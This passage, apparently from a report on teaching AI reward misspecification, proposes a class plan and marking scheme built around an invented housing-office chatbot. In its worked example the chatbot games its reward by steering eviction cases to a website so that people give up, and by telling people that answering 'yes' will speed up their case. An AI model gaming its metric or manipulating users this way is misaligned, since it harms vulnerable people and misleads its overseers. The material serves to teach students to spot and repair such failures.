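One of the three survey questions combined ethics and safety reasoning, so the answers can't show which one students thought they had learned, even though the course was designed around the difference. Self-reports are good evidence that students found a course without programming tolerable or that some wanted fewer guest lectures, but they can't show that a student would diagnose an unfamiliar failure correctly. Someone who has never watched a remedy fail may well be overconfident. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did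 not test students before and after the course or have the final reports marked independently. One group's project did become a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is better evidence of skill than the survey, but only for that group.

### What the teachers need to know

The table below suggests what a teacher needs to know for each of the seven steps of failure analysis. The table and the class plan after it are this report's own proposals, and nobody has tried either.

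| Step | What a teacher needs to know | Who could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| State the intent | What the people affected want, and where they disagree | Philosopher, or someone who knows the service |
| Write down the reward | How to read the scoring rule, including what it fails to record | Machine learning instructor, or anyone with a good handout |
| Find the highest-scoring behaviour | Basic optimisation, and a habit of looking for odd strategies | Either, if the case is small |
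| Compare it with the intent | Who loses by the difference, and how much it matters | Philosopher |
| Locate the fault | How rewards, training and environments produce behaviour | Machine learning instructor |
| Repair it | How to change the system, and what the new reward would neglect | Both |
| Test the repair | How to run the system, or what happened when someone else did | Machine learning instructor |

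A philosopher who learned one case well could teach the first four steps without help. Unexpected answers from students are most likely to need a technical reply in the last three steps.

### A specimen class

This plan is for a single 75-minute class with two teachers, one from philosophy and one from machine learning. It uses an invented chatbot so students can do all the calculations by hand.

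A city housing office gets messages from 100 people a day. Sixty have simple questions and 40 face eviction. The office's chatbot can answer a message itself, pass the person to a human adviser or send them to the office's website. It earns one point for each person who doesn't write again within 24 hours. Its own answers help 50 of the people with simple questions, and those 50 don't write again. If it passes the 40 people facing eviction to advisers, 30 get help, but only ten of the 40 stop writing, because advisers usually have to ask for documents. If it sends the 40 to the website instead, only four get help, but 35 stop writing, most of them because they have given up.

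| What the chatbot does | People helped | Points for silence | Points for each "yes" a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers simple questions, passes evictions to advisers | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Answers simple questions, sends evictions to the website | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Does the same, and tells everyone that a "yes" will speed up their case | 54 | 85 | 90 |

At first, students see only the first two rows, without the last column. Sending people to the website earns 25 more points than sending them to advisers, but helps 26 fewer people. One natural fix is to ask everyone a week later whether their problem is solved, and to give the chatbot a point for each "yes". If people answer honestly, sending them to advisers now earns 80 points, compared with 54 for the website. The teachers then reveal the third row, in which the chatbot has learned to ask people to answer "yes".

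| Minutes | What students do | Who leads | What the other teacher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Write one sentence on what the chatbot is for, before they see the reward | Philosopher | Picks out sentences that nobody could check |
| 10–25 | Calculate the points for the first two behaviours and compare them with their sentence | Machine learning instructor | Asks who loses when the chatbot scores well |
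| 25–45 | In pairs, locate the fault, write a new reward and predict one way the chatbot could game it | Machine learning instructor | Asks what the new reward leaves out |
| 45–55 | Test their repair against a behaviour they haven't seen | Machine learning instructor | Compares the results with students' predictions |
| 55–75 | Decide which people should see an adviser first when there aren't enough advisers | Philosopher | Checks the numbers in students' arguments |

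The hidden behaviour has to fit the repair. A pair who reward the chatbot for every person it passes to an adviser should see it pass on all 100, so that people facing eviction wait behind people asking about opening hours. A pair who reward second messages should see it give half an answer to make people write back. Students who played the dishwashing game in Barcelona mostly thought of the same few hacks. Pairs may also think of the same few repairs, so the instructor could prepare a list in advance. A philosopher teaching alone could manage with that list until a pair proposed something not on it. Even with an expert present, this test covers only the behaviours the teachers have thought of.

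In the exercise for the last 20 minutes, the office cuts its advisers' hours, so they can see only 25 of the 40 people facing eviction. Half of the 40 have easier cases, and advisers help 90% of those they see. The other half have harder cases, perhaps because they are ill or owe more rent, and advisers help 60% of those they see. On average, seeing the easier cases first helps 21 people (18 of the first 20 and three of the other five), while seeing the harder cases first helps 16.5 (12 of the first 20 and 4.5 of the other five).

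A chatbot that earns a point for each person it actually helps would send the easier cases to the advisers first. Students who thought they had only fixed a fault will find that their new reward favors one side of a dispute about fairness. The philosopher asks each student to choose an order for the cases and defend it to someone who would go without help because of it. Further repairs can't settle the dispute, because some reasonable people would want the system to put easier cases first and others would want it to start with the harder ones.

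The plan is tight, and Barak's overrun suggests that it will not all fit in the class. The written part of the last argument could become homework. The test at minute 45 should stay in class, since it is the students' only chance to see a repair fail.

### Marking the work

Each student hands in one sheet with five parts, worth two marks each:

- a purpose for the chatbot that someone could check
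- the points for the first two behaviours
- a new reward, with a calculation showing that it ranks the advisers above the website
- a prediction of how the chatbot could game the new reward, specific enough to test
- a choice of who sees an adviser first, with a reason and a reply to the strongest objection

An assistant can check the second and third parts with a calculator, and can test the fourth by working out what the predicted behaviour would score. Students shouldn't lose marks if their repair fails against the hidden behaviour. Otherwise, those who had heard about last year's class could game the mark by writing a reward that blocked only that behaviour. A student whose repair fails in the way they predicted has also understood the problem better than one whose repair works by luck.

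For the fifth part, the marker has to judge the reasons a student gives, whichever order they choose. Quinn makes his students take a side even when they find both arguments strong, and grades their essays with a standard rubric. Northeastern's computer science assistants also graded with a rubric, so a department could grade this part without philosophy students. The philosopher and an assistant could each mark the same 20 sheets first and discuss any they scored differently.

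Moral arguments also contain claims that an assistant can check. For example, a student who writes that seeing the harder cases first would help more people is mistaken, because it would help four or five fewer a day. If the student accepts this but argues that people with the worst problems should still come first, the marker has to weigh that reason.

It would be best for students to do all this on paper in class, because a chatbot could easily complete the sheet at home, including the prediction of how another chatbot would cheat. Niekum lets his students use generative AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which he uses to check that they have understood the work.
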